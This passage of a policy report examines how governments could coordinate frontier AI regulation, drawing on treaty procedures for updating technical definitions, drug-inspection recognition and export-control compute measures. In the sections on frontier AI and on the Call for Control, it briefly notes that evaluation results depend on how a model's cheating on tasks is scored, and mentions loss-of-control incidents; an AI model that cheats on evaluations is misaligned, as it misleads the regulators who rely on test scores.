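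Another article, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. The comparison is sometimes easy, since a 15-day deadline is weaker than a 72-hour one. It would be harder if a state required reports within 48 hours, sooner than the federal rule, but covered fewer incidents because it counted only those that injured someone. A court that compared the laws one provision at a time might keep the shorter deadline, while one that compared them as a whole could decide either way. California's Office of Emergency Services makes a similar comparison before any developer relies on it, but under a federal floor, developers might have to wait for a lawsuit.

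*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that speakers at a conference on 1 December disagreed about how far Congress should override state AI laws. Matt Schruers of the technology trade group CCIA wanted one national standard. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposal to override state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no end date. LawAI's commentary on the broader federal draft of June favoured narrower limits on the states and somewhat stronger federal powers.

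In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the bill, hoped for a committee hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### How the EU and US recognise each other's factory inspections

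Medicines regulators have much more experience of accepting each other's work. The EU and the US both require drug makers to follow good manufacturing practice, which includes rules on clean equipment, trained staff and accurate records. For years, inspectors from both sides visited the same factories to check much the same things.

In 1998 the EU and the US signed a mutual recognition agreement that gave them three years to assess each other's medicine inspectorates, but that period ended without recognition. They tried again from 2014, after Congress had given the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to rely on foreign inspections, and agreed a new annex in 2017.

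The FDA had to assess each EU country separately because each has its own inspectorate. It had recognised eight by November 2017 and recognised the last of the 28 in July 2019. That was 21 years after the original agreement and about five years after the second attempt began.

The agreement only requires the EU and US systems to be similar enough that an inspection report from one side gives the other the information it needs, so their procedures can differ. Each side still decides for itself whether to approve a medicine. It accepts the other's inspection reports, but doesn't treat compliance with the other's whole law as sufficient. The EU and the US also left some products for later, and added veterinary medicines only in 2023.

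Either side can suspend its recognition of a single inspectorate without ending the agreement. It has to give objective reasons in writing, and the two sides can then discuss what the inspectorate must fix. During the suspension, the side that suspended recognition doesn't have to accept the inspectorate's new reports, but it continues to accept older ones unless it has health or safety grounds to reject them. If the FDA lost confidence in one EU member's inspectors, it could keep relying on those of the other 26.

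AI regulators could copy the suspension rules more easily than the timetable. There were decades of medicine inspections to examine, and a factory may use the same equipment for years. AI institutes are new and change their methods often, so a five-year assessment would cover tests the institute had already abandoned. A quicker assessment could concentrate on what changes slowly, such as an institute's independence, its staff's competence and how it finds its own mistakes.

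### When one side changes its definition

Suppose Countries A and B both regulate models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and each treats compliance with the other's law as compliance with its own. Two years later, A extends its law to any model that completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks, but B doesn't change its law.

A company in B then distils a small model with 5 × 10^24 operations that completes 60% of the tasks. B's law doesn't cover the model, so the company has no duties under it. If A still has to accept compliance with B's law, the company can sell its model in A without any assessment, while a company in A with an identical model has the full set of duties. The agreement therefore exempts developers in B from A's reform.

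A would have had less trouble if it had accepted only auditors' reports, because no auditor in B has written one about this model and A could ask for one. The change would not have affected the acceptance of test data. If B's institute had tested the model and kept a full record, A could apply its new threshold to the result.

B could cause the same problem by loosening its law. If it raised its threshold to 3 × 10^26 operations, its law would no longer cover a model trained with 2 × 10^26, while A's still would.

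Advance notice helps in both cases. The FRONTIER Act would delay any increase in its thresholds for at least 180 days after the final rule is published. The Under Secretary would also have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the result, so foreign regulators would know roughly when to expect a change. An EU delegated act can give less warning, since its objection period is normally three months. Notice of a draft is more useful than notice of a final rule, because the other country still has time to comment or begin amending its own law.

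Changes in practice are harder to notice than changes in a statute. The European Commission could revise its guidelines on counting compute, or an institute could switch to a weaker harness, while the legal definition stayed the same. A duty to give notice only of changes in legislation would cover neither.

A transition period lets developers rely on old assessments for a while after the change. This does little harm if the change mainly affects paperwork. But if A changed its law because small models had turned out to be good at hacking, a six-month transition period would leave those models unassessed until it ended. A could limit the transition to models already on the market and apply its new rule to later ones immediately.

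A can also suspend only part of the recognition. It could keep accepting B's law for models above 10^26, where the two laws still match, and assess the smaller models itself. A could also split recognition by subject. If it added manipulation to the risks that auditors must cover, it could still accept B's reports on weapons and cyberattacks and ask developers for a supplement on manipulation.

A suspension with no reassessment date can easily become permanent. If B adopts the same hacking test, A has to check that B's institute applies it properly and gets similar scores, which could take months. If B decides against the test, partial recognition may be the best lasting arrangement, since two governments can reasonably disagree about small models.

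California's clause has no notice period, transition or scheduled review, but it requires the state to end recognition when the rules stop being equivalent. The medicines agreement allows a more gradual response but lets each side decide whether to suspend. That discretion could be a weakness in AI, where a government might keep accepting a partner's inadequate assessments to avoid a trade dispute.

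### Lower costs and the weakest regulator

If each assessment cost $2 million, a developer that needed one for each of five regulators could save $8 million by having them all accept the same one. Fewer people would need access to an unreleased model, which would lower the risk of leaks. The evaluators who would have repeated the work could examine other models instead.

The cost figures in the American debate are weak evidence about frontier models. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA attributes to faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, only a handful of which are frontier laws. Schruers is right that conflicting rules can be hardest on small businesses,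 but few small businesses train models with more than 10^26 operations.

The main danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. If five regulators accept each other's findings and one has low standards, a developer with poor safeguards can get its assessment there and then sell in all five jurisdictions, which makes the lowest standard the effective one everywhere.

Duplicate assessments also let one regulator catch another's mistakes. If three regulators each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2^3, or 0.8%. If all three rely on one regulator's assessment, the chance is 20%. It rises to 50% if the developer chooses a regulator that misses half of such flaws. The benefit of duplication is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because regulators that use the same tests tend to make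 the same mistakes.

Accepting another regulator's law also means accepting its weaknesses. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California's law is hard to update and that federal agencies should be able to set and enforce standards. A regulator that treated compliance with SB 53 as sufficient would have the same difficulty keeping up with the technology, even if its own law were easy to amend.

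Regulators can reduce these risks and keep most of the savings. The medicines agreement lets each side do its own inspection when it has a specific concern, and an AI agreement could add random checks. If each recheck cost $2 million, rechecking one model in ten would cost an average of $200,000 per model and make it hard for a regulator to conceal lenient assessments for long.

A rule that only the developer's home regulator may assess a model would stop developers from seeking out a lenient regulator. But the home regulator may be under the most pressure to help a national champion.

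The risk also depends on the duty involved. Deadlines for incident reports are easy to compare, since 72 hours is stricter than 15 days, so a regulator risks little by accepting another's deadline. It is much harder to tell whether another country's auditors are too generous about a developer's safeguards, so a regulator has good reason to ask for the test data and reach its own conclusion.

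## How international agreements in other fields update technical definitions

Recognition between two regulators becomes difficult when one of them changes a definition alone. Governments have dealt with this in fields such as ozone-depleting chemicals, ships, road vehicles, chemical weapons and computer exports by agreeing in advance how to change shared definitions together. Computer exports are the closest parallel to frontier AI, because governments had to replace their measure of computing power as well as change the threshold.

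### Adjusting a number in the Montreal Protocol

A change to a treaty normally binds a country only after that country ratifies it, which can take years. The 1987 *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lets its members adjust some of its numbers by vote, without waiting for each country to ratify the change.

Under Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol, members can adjust the ozone-depleting potential assigned to each listed chemical, and the amounts and dates for phasing chemicals out. They base these adjustments on expert assessments, which take place at least every four years. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. If members try and fail to reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds majority.

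Originally, the countries in that majority also had to account for at least half of all members' consumption. A later amendment, published by the UN Environment Programme, replaced this condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among all other members, so neither group can outvote the other.

An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol binds every member, including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the UN sends formal notice, under a provision reproduced with the Meeting of the Parties' *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. A country is bound even if it does not respond to the notice, and one that disagrees can avoid the adjustment only by leaving the treaty.

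In December 1995 the parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened the cap on hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a group of chemicals used in refrigeration. Their *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaced the words "three point one" with "two point eight" in the formula for the cap. According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), the change took effect on 5 August 1996, eight months after the vote. Counting the notice period before the meeting, the process took at least 14 months.

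This procedure doesn't cover new chemicals. To add one, members have to amend the treaty under Article 2(10), and the amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. For AI, moving a compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would resemble an adjustment, while replacing compute with a capability test would be more like adding a chemical.

### Tacit acceptance at the International Maritime Organization

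Amendments to shipping treaties used to need explicit acceptance from a set share of countries, such as two-thirds. The IMO, the UN's shipping agency, says this led to long delays, so it devised "tacit acceptance". An amendment now takes effect on a set date unless enough countries object before then.

SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, uses tacit acceptance to amend most of its technical rules. A government proposes a change, and the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopts it by a two-thirds vote. Under Article VIII, reproduced by i-law, the amendment then counts as accepted after two years, or after another period of at least one year if two-thirds of the governments voting choose it. It is blocked if more than a third of the governments object, or if the objecting governments' combined merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. If the amendment is accepted despite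 objections, the countries that objected aren't bound by it.

Silence therefore counts as consent. A government too short of staff to study an amendment is bound by default.

In November 2014 the committee adopted a rule requiring shippers to verify the weight of a packed container before it goes on a ship. The rule took effect about 19 months later, on 1 July 2016. By contrast, IMO members adopted an amendment to the organisation's founding convention in November 1991, but it needed explicit acceptance by two-thirds of them and did not take effect until December 2008. That amendment only gave a committee formal status, so a lack of urgency probably explains some of the 17-year delay.

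Countries kept ratification for some changes. Changes to the Articles of SOLAS or to its first chapter still bind only the governments that accept them, according to the treaty text reproduced in South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951*.

### Vehicle regulations under the 1958 Agreement

The UN's 1958 Agreement lets countries approve vehicles and parts under shared regulations and accept each other's approvals. RoadSafe counted 54 member countries and 143 regulations when it reported on the agreement's latest revision. The United States isn't a member, and American manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of getting government approval first.

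Members draft the regulations in a UN forum and approve them by a four-fifths vote. Under the text published by the European Commission (2015), a new regulation then counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the members object within six months. A country can choose not to apply a particular regulation.

The procedure can change a numerical limit quickly. A 2020 regulation allowed cars to steer themselves in a motorway lane at up to 60 km/h. Members voted in June 2022 to raise the limit to 130 km/h, and the change took effect in January 2023.

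Changing the voting rule took much longer. The old threshold was two-thirds, which the EU could reach with its own votes, according to a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *World Forum for the Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations*. Australia, Malaysia, Russia and Japan proposed four-fifths instead. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Revision 3 of the 1958 Agreement* (2014) shows that voting was the last open issue in February 2014, but the revision took effect only in September 2017. Because it changed the agreement itself, any single member could have blocked it by objecting within six months, according to a United Nations notice of 2016.

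A shared AI threshold could run into the same dispute. If each of the EU's 27 countries had a vote, a two-thirds rule might let the EU set the threshold for everyone else.

### Adding Novichok agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in three schedules, which determine what members must declare and open to inspection. Any member can propose a change, which the convention's Executive Council of 41 member countries then examines. If the council recommends the change, the change is approved unless a member objects within 90 days. An objection sends the proposal to a conference of all members, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus. An approved change normally binds every member 180 days after formal notice.

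In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. That October, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of these agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, which list controlled chemicals. Russia then proposed its own additions. The convention's executive council recommended the joint proposal in January 2019, but the 90-day procedure did not lead to its approval. On 27 November 2019, the conference of member states adopted the joint proposal and a revised version of Russia's by consensus. The additions took effect on 7 June 2020, almost 20 months after the first proposal, and were the first since the convention took effect in 1997.

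The new entries mostly describe families of chemicals by their common structure, so they cover variants that nobody has made yet. The convention also bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule, so an outdated list weakens inspections but does not make new chemical weapons legal. The EU AI Act has a similar safeguard because the Commission can designate models.

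### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates 42 countries' export controls on weapons and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its founding text commits members to review their lists of controlled items regularly to reflect new technology. An Experts Group works on the lists, and all members decide by consensus at a meeting usually held every December.

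Each country then applies the changes under its own law and makes its own decisions on exports, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*. A member that stays silent at the meeting consents to the change, but the change doesn't affect its exporters until its government acts, so a country can delay applying the change for a while by doing nothing.

The members controlled computers above a certain performance, which they originally measured as composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). US officials repeatedly raised their CTP threshold during the 1990s, but by the early 2000s the formula itself no longer worked as a measure of performance.

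### Why composite theoretical performance failed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), from the agency that runs US controls on dual-use exports, sets out how CTP worked. Officials first rated each processor:

TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

Here R is the number of operations per second, in millions, and WL is the word length, or how many bits each number has. Longer words allow more precise calculations. A 64-bit operation counts in full, since 1/3 + 64/96 = 1, and a 16-bit operation counts half. If a processor could do both, the higher rating applied.

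Officials then added up the processors' ratings, counting the fastest in full and the others in part. If the processors shared memory, each of the others counted for 75% of its rating. Four processors that shared memory, each rated at 10,000 MTOPS, therefore gave a computer a rating of 10,000 + 3 × 7,500 = 32,500 MTOPS.

CTP began to overstate scientific capability when manufacturers added instructions for video and sound to cheap processors. Suppose a processor runs at 3 billion cycles per second and does two 64-bit operations per cycle. Its rating is 6,000 MTOPS. If it can also do eight 16-bit operations per cycle, each counted as half a 64-bit operation, its rating rises to 12,000 MTOPS, although it is no better at the 64-bit calculations used in science and weapons design. The bureau confirms that short operations could inflate a computer's rated scientific capability by up to a factor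 of two.

CTP also arguably understated vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers at once and matter more for national security. A military machine could rank below a collection of ordinary ones, so any threshold low enough to cover it would cover them too. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* notes that American computer companies had complained for years that MTOPS no longer reflected the technology.

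### What adjusted peak performance changed

The replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits. It is measured in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second:

APP = W1 × R1 + W2 × R2 + … + Wn × Rn

R is each processor's speed, and the weight W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The processor in the example does 6 billion 64-bit operations per second, so it now counts for 0.0018 WT, and its video instructions add nothing. A computer would need 417 of these processors to exceed the new threshold of 0.75 WT, but only 139 vector processors of the same speed.

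The weights are partly a judgement. The bureau calls the 0.3 weight a "rough approximation" of how ordinary processors performed compared with vector ones across a range of applications. APP also leaves out processors connected only by a local area network, so a buyer could build a large cluster from computers that each fell below the threshold. The bureau accepted that widely available clusters, including Chinese ones, had made lower performance levels hard to control.

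Experts had been suggesting alternatives to CTP since 1999. Some wanted to count processors, and others wanted a more complex formula that included memory speed, but these measures were hard to define or required manufacturers' confidential data. In December 2000, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, recommended that an expert panel study the options. The Commerce Department convened one in 2004, according to GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers* (2006). Meanwhile, President Bush had raised the old threshold again, to 190,000 MTOPS.

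Once the Americans had a formula, the rest went quickly. Wassenaar's members received the proposed 0.75 WT threshold in April 2005 and agreed to it eight months later, in December. It entered US law on 24 April 2006. The whole process took about seven years, most of it spent finding a better measure.

### Converting old thresholds into new ones

MTOPS cannot be converted to WT at a fixed rate, because two computers with the same CTP can have different APPs. For some minor US thresholds, the bureau found a chip whose CTP was close to the old threshold, calculated its APP and rounded up. A threshold of 6 MTOPS, about the level of an Intel 386 chip, became 0.00001 WT. AI regulators could similarly test a model trained with about 10^26 operations and use its score as their first capability threshold. The result would depend heavily on which model they chose, so testing several would be better.

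The bureau didn't convert the main threshold this way, and the new threshold was looser. Since 2002 the US had licensed 29 computers for export with extensive conditions, and GAO found that all but one of them would no longer need a licence. GAO couldn't establish why officials had chosen 0.75 WT over other figures, because they hadn't documented their steps. Officials had also relied on a list of supercomputers whose owners reported their own results. The Commerce and Defense Departments disagreed, saying they had compared data from government, industry, academia and intelligence agencies.

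Both sides could be right. APP may well have been the better measure, but it was introduced together with a new threshold, so outsiders could not easily tell how much of the loosening came from correcting the formula and how much from a decision to control less.

The bureau also found an old mistake while rewriting its rules. Officials had raised the main threshold several times from 260 MTOPS but had "repeatedly overlooked" a related figure of 500 MTOPS elsewhere in the regulations. If one agency can overlook a number in its own rules, several governments with copies of the same threshold probably will too.

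### From an agreed number to national law

In December 2021 Wassenaar's members raised the APP threshold from 29 to 70 WT. New servers for banks, hospitals and other businesses would soon have exceeded the old level, and members expected the increase to allow for a few years' growth, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). The new threshold applied in the US from 14 March 2023, about 15 months after members agreed to it. Members had also agreed to an increase in December 2009, but the required report to Congress didn't go out until February 2011, according to the bureau.

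The EU also has delays in updating its control list. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) announced on 4 December 2025 that members had stopped controlling certain underwater vision and lighting systems, which they considered to have no military significance. The EU removed the corresponding entries on 20 November 2026.

Computer controls could tolerate these delays better than AI rules could. Between 2005 and 2021 the agreed threshold rose about 93-fold, from 0.75 to 70 WT, or about 33% a year. If the training compute of leading models keeps growing four- or fivefold a year, it will increase that much in about three years.

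### How Russia's veto led to a second list

Russia is a member of Wassenaar and can block any decision. Its veto of several proposed controls led the EU and a growing number of countries to adopt them on their own, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

According to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), EU member states confirmed on 23 May 2025 that they had accepted commitments outside the consensus decisions, which allowed the European Commission to add quantum computers, very powerful chips and other items to the EU list. The Commission adopted its *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) that September and published it in November, less than six months after the confirmation. A further update in November 2026 extended the controls to some less powerful data-centre chips.

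For these chips, the EU uses a different measure, Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the word length in bits. Take a hypothetical AI chip that does 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers but only 10^13 on 64-bit ones. Its TPP is 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, well above the EU's original threshold of 6,000. Its APP as a non-vector processor is 3 WT, far below the threshold of 70.

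Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) ignores low-precision operations. This made sense in 2005, when they were mostly used for video and sound, but AI developers now use them for most of their training. Because APP was designed to correct for one change in hardware, it became a poor measure after the next, and the EU added a second measure.

Acting without Russia was faster than waiting for it to agree, but Wassenaar's members no longer all restrict exports of the same chips. AI regulators would face the same trade-off between speed and consistency if they acted without an uncooperative partner.

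### The five procedures compared

| Agreement | Who proposes | How a change is adopted | What silence means | Can a country stay out? | One real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (adjustments) | Any member, drawing on expert assessments | Consensus, or two-thirds with majorities in both groups of countries | Nothing; the vote binds everyone | Only by leaving | Cap on refrigerants: 8 months from the vote |
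| SOLAS (technical rules) | Any member government | Two-thirds vote, then too few objections to block it | Consent | Yes, by objecting in time | Container weights: 19 months from the vote |
| 1958 Agreement | Members, in a UN forum | Four-fifths vote, then objections from no more than one-fifth | Consent | Yes, by not applying the regulation | Speed limit for self-steering cars: 7 months from the vote |
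| Chemical Weapons Convention (schedules) | Any member | Council recommendation without objections, or a vote of all members | Consent to the council's recommendation | Only by leaving | Novichok agents: 20 months from the proposal |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Any member | Consensus | Consent at the meeting, but no change in national law | In practice, by not acting | APP: 12 months from the proposal to US law |

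The times aren't strictly comparable, since some start from the vote and others from the proposal. SOLAS is also slow partly to give shipowners and ports time to prepare.

### An imagined change to a shared compute threshold

Suppose ten countries share a threshold of 10^26 operations, and three of them are home to frontier developers. Better training methods have made smaller models dangerous, so on 1 June 2027 one country proposes lowering the threshold to 3 × 10^25. The table shows what could happen under the Montreal Protocol's procedure and under Wassenaar's, assuming delays like those in the real cases.

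| Date | Montreal procedure | Wassenaar procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2027 | The secretariat circulates the proposal | Experts start discussing the proposal |
| 3 December 2027 | Eight countries vote for it, including two of the three with developers | One country objects, so nothing changes |
| 3 February 2028 | Members receive formal notice | Experts are still discussing the proposal |
| 3 August 2028 | The new threshold applies in all ten countries | The old threshold still applies everywhere |
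| 6 December 2028 | No further step | All ten countries agree |
| November 2029 | No further step | Country A applies the new threshold |
| March 2030 | No further step | Country B applies the new threshold |

A rule change takes 14 months under the Montreal procedure and takes effect everywhere on the same day. Under Wassenaar's procedure, it takes 29 months in Country A and 33 in Country B, so the two countries' thresholds differ for four months.

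In this example, the proposal needs a majority of the countries with developers and a majority of the countries without them, as the Montreal Protocol requires a majority of each of its two groups. If two of the three countries with developers had voted against the proposal, it would have failed even with eight votes in favour.

Even 14 months may be too slow. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a threshold of 3 × 10^25 that was right in June 2027 should be about 8 × 10^24 by August 2028.

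The Montreal Protocol's procedure is less useful for raising a threshold. The protocol lets members adopt stricter rules than it requires, and a country with the same freedom under an AI treaty could keep its old, lower threshold. Developers would then face two thresholds. The treaty could prevent this by limiting stricter national rules, but that limit would be much harder to negotiate.

If countries want to replace compute with a capability test, the Wassenaar procedure is better suited than a treaty modelled on the Montreal Protocol. Wassenaar's members switched from Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP) to Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) with the same kind of decision they use to change a numerical threshold. Under a Montreal-style treaty, replacing compute would probably need an amendment, and countries that didn't ratify it would stay on the old measure.

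### Why frontier AI is a harder case

Most of these procedures belong to treaties whose members agreed, when they joined, that later changes could bind them without another ratification. No treaty sets a shared compute threshold for AI models, so governments would first have to negotiate one that does and persuade their legislatures to give up some control over the threshold.

AI regulators could avoid a treaty by copying the Wassenaar Arrangement, but that also took time to set up. The 17 members of CoCom, the Cold War export-control group, decided in November 1993 to replace it, and the new lists applied from November 1996. The members kept using CoCom's lists in the meantime, whereas AI regulators have no common threshold to use during such a gap.

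Members of the Montreal Protocol also agree on the direction of change, since they all want to use less of the chemicals it controls. AI regulators may not, since some may want to raise a shared threshold and others to lower it. A vote can settle that dispute for a while, but the losing side will have less reason to stay in the agreement.

The hardest difference to overcome is that these bodies measure things that are easier to measure consistently than AI capability. Two competent laboratories will identify the same molecule, and two ports should get nearly the same weight for a container. Officials can calculate adjusted peak performance (APP) from a computer's specifications without running a test. Training compute is almost as simple to calculate, once regulators agree on whether to count synthetic data. Capability results can depend on choices such as how to score cheating, as METR's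 results for GPT-5.6 Sol did.

Tacit acceptance works when countries trust the committee's technical work enough not to object. Suppose ten countries all want to cover models that can complete 24-hour tasks, but four think the committee's test should count cheating as success. Under SOLAS, an amendment fails if more than one-third of countries object, so those four could block the 24-hour threshold even though all ten support it.

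## Proposals for keeping expert bodies aligned over time

If four out of ten governments can block a threshold because they distrust its test, a shared definition depends on expert bodies continuing to agree on measurement. Two bodies that start from the same document can still diverge, because each has to turn its wording into tests and revise those tests as models improve.

Institutes in two countries might start with the same 100 hacking tasks and both call a model dangerous if it completes half of them. Some tasks become too easy or leak into training data, so each institute might replace 15 a year, choosing them at random without consulting the other. After three years, each would still use about 61 of the original tasks (100 × 0.85^3), but they would share only about 38 (100 × 0.85^6). Their written rule would be the same, but most of their tasks would differ. If the institutes agreed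 every year on a new common set, they would always share at least about 72 tasks.

### Why expert bodies drift apart

The bodies work for governments that want different things from them. The EU AI Office needs evidence it can use to enforce a law, while the center at NIST also has to protect American developers from foreign rules. AISI has no law to enforce and can spend more time on research. Governments did not ask their institutes to reach identical conclusions. When they announced plans for an international network in May 2024, the UK government described the aim as "complementarity and interoperability".

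Some of the best evidence, particularly on biological and cyber capabilities, is secret. Britain and Canada can exchange sensitive reports through the Five Eyes alliance, but six of the International Network's ten members, including Japan and the EU, don't belong to it. An institute that has read a classified report may have good reason to recommend a lower threshold but be unable to tell the others why, so they would see only that it had become more cautious.

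Access to models is also unequal and can change suddenly. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on 12 June to comply, although it thought the government's security concern didn't justify doing so. French President Emmanuel Macron called the directive a "strictly nationalist" reaction and promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation failed. By autumn, selected American organisations had Mythos 5.1, while the EU's cybersecurity agency had only just received its predecessor. Experts who can't test the same models at the same time will form different views of what the best models can do.

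Many countries also lack the capacity to test models themselves. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, examined 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A country without testers can adopt another's conclusions, which keeps the two formally aligned, but it may not notice when the other country's tests go out of date.

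### What scientific panels can contribute

Governments can at least start from the same evidence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, which reviews research for governments taking part in the international AI summits. He also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* compared to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. On 21 September 2026, the UN panel released its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to work with the panel.

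Such panels could be most useful for supplying the numbers behind a threshold. Suppose two regulators want to keep covering the same capability, but one thinks training efficiency triples each year and the other thinks it increases sixfold. After three years, their thresholds will differ by a factor of eight, even though they agree on everything else. If both took the rate from the same report and updated it on the same date, the gap would disappear, even if the rate later turned out to be wrong.

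A scientific panel can't decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a political choice, and it usually can't publish classified test results, but it can help define common terms. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The following month, the American agencies published their own definition of an "SI control incident".

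### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the UN on 21 September 2026. In it, they ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). They also want mandatory testing before companies deploy models, and for governments to share reports of serious safety incidents.

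Crossing a threshold would only trigger a meeting, which makes the proposal easier to accept. If the test was wrong, governments lose a few days, whereas a mistaken classification under a law can burden a developer for months. Governments could also meet without first aligning their definitions.

Hindustan Times (2026) counted 22 leaders who had endorsed the call, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, as well as European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said effective safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

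The United States, China, Britain, France and India had not signed the declaration by 24 September, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026). All seven models that Sexton counted at the frontier that May came from developers in the US, China and France. The Commission can enforce the AI Act against these developers when they sell in the EU, but none of them is based in a country that signed. ChannelNews suggests that some non-signatories may have wanted to lead their own initiative. The British prime minister prefers to develop safety standards through the G20, which the UK will chair in 2027.

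As Hindustan Times points out, the call isn't binding, doesn't create an agency and doesn't specify the thresholds. The thresholds will be the hardest part to negotiate. A result can depend on how the test scores cheating, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, so governments would need to either agree on a scoring rule in advance or let any member call a meeting on plausible evidence.

An earlier appeal, made in September 2025, also left the details to governments. More than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked for international "red lines" for AI to be in operation by the end of 2026. Transformer noted that their statement didn't specify what the red lines should be. Less than a month before that deadline, governments don't appear to have agreed on any.

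### The Paris call

France held its own meeting on 9 November 2026. The resulting Paris call commits signatories to common technical criteria for assessing risk, which should make results for different models easier to compare, according to Arab48. Signatories would also publish non-sensitive results in a common format and warn each other about serious incidents, such as a loss of control. These commitments address drift more directly than the Call for Control does, because experts who regularly see each other's results can notice when their methods diverge.

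France, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Bahrain signed, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Macron said he had secured commitments "from everyone", according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). But Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone did not sign, although their leaders took part. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also attended, while the list of participants included no official EU representative. A scheme for comparing assessments would be much less useful without the AI Office, which receives risk reports from developers under the EU's code of practice.

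The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Her position is compatible with the call if countries share their measurements and decide separately how to respond.

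Other proposals are less detailed. After the G7 summit in June, some democracies planned to start building a platform for common standards within months, according to cash.ch's *G7-Gipfel*. At that summit, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for an international forum to set globally accepted testing standards. Amodei told the Security Council in September that governments should start with narrow agreements that everyone can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems that could keep pace with the technology.

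### An agency modelled on the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would similarly spread the benefits of AI and check that countries supervise it properly. Countries would keep their own regulators, and the agency would harmonise and monitor their work.

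Belfield wants the agency to grow out of the institutes' network in five phases:

1. Institutes run their first evaluations of frontier models.
2. Governments develop the network of institutes.
3. AI summits agree on safeguards.
4. The agency begins to monitor whether countries comply.
5. It tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

The network has completed several joint exercises, so the first two phases are under way. But in 2025 its members narrowed its mandate to the science of measurement, which makes it a less likely place to negotiate or police safeguards.

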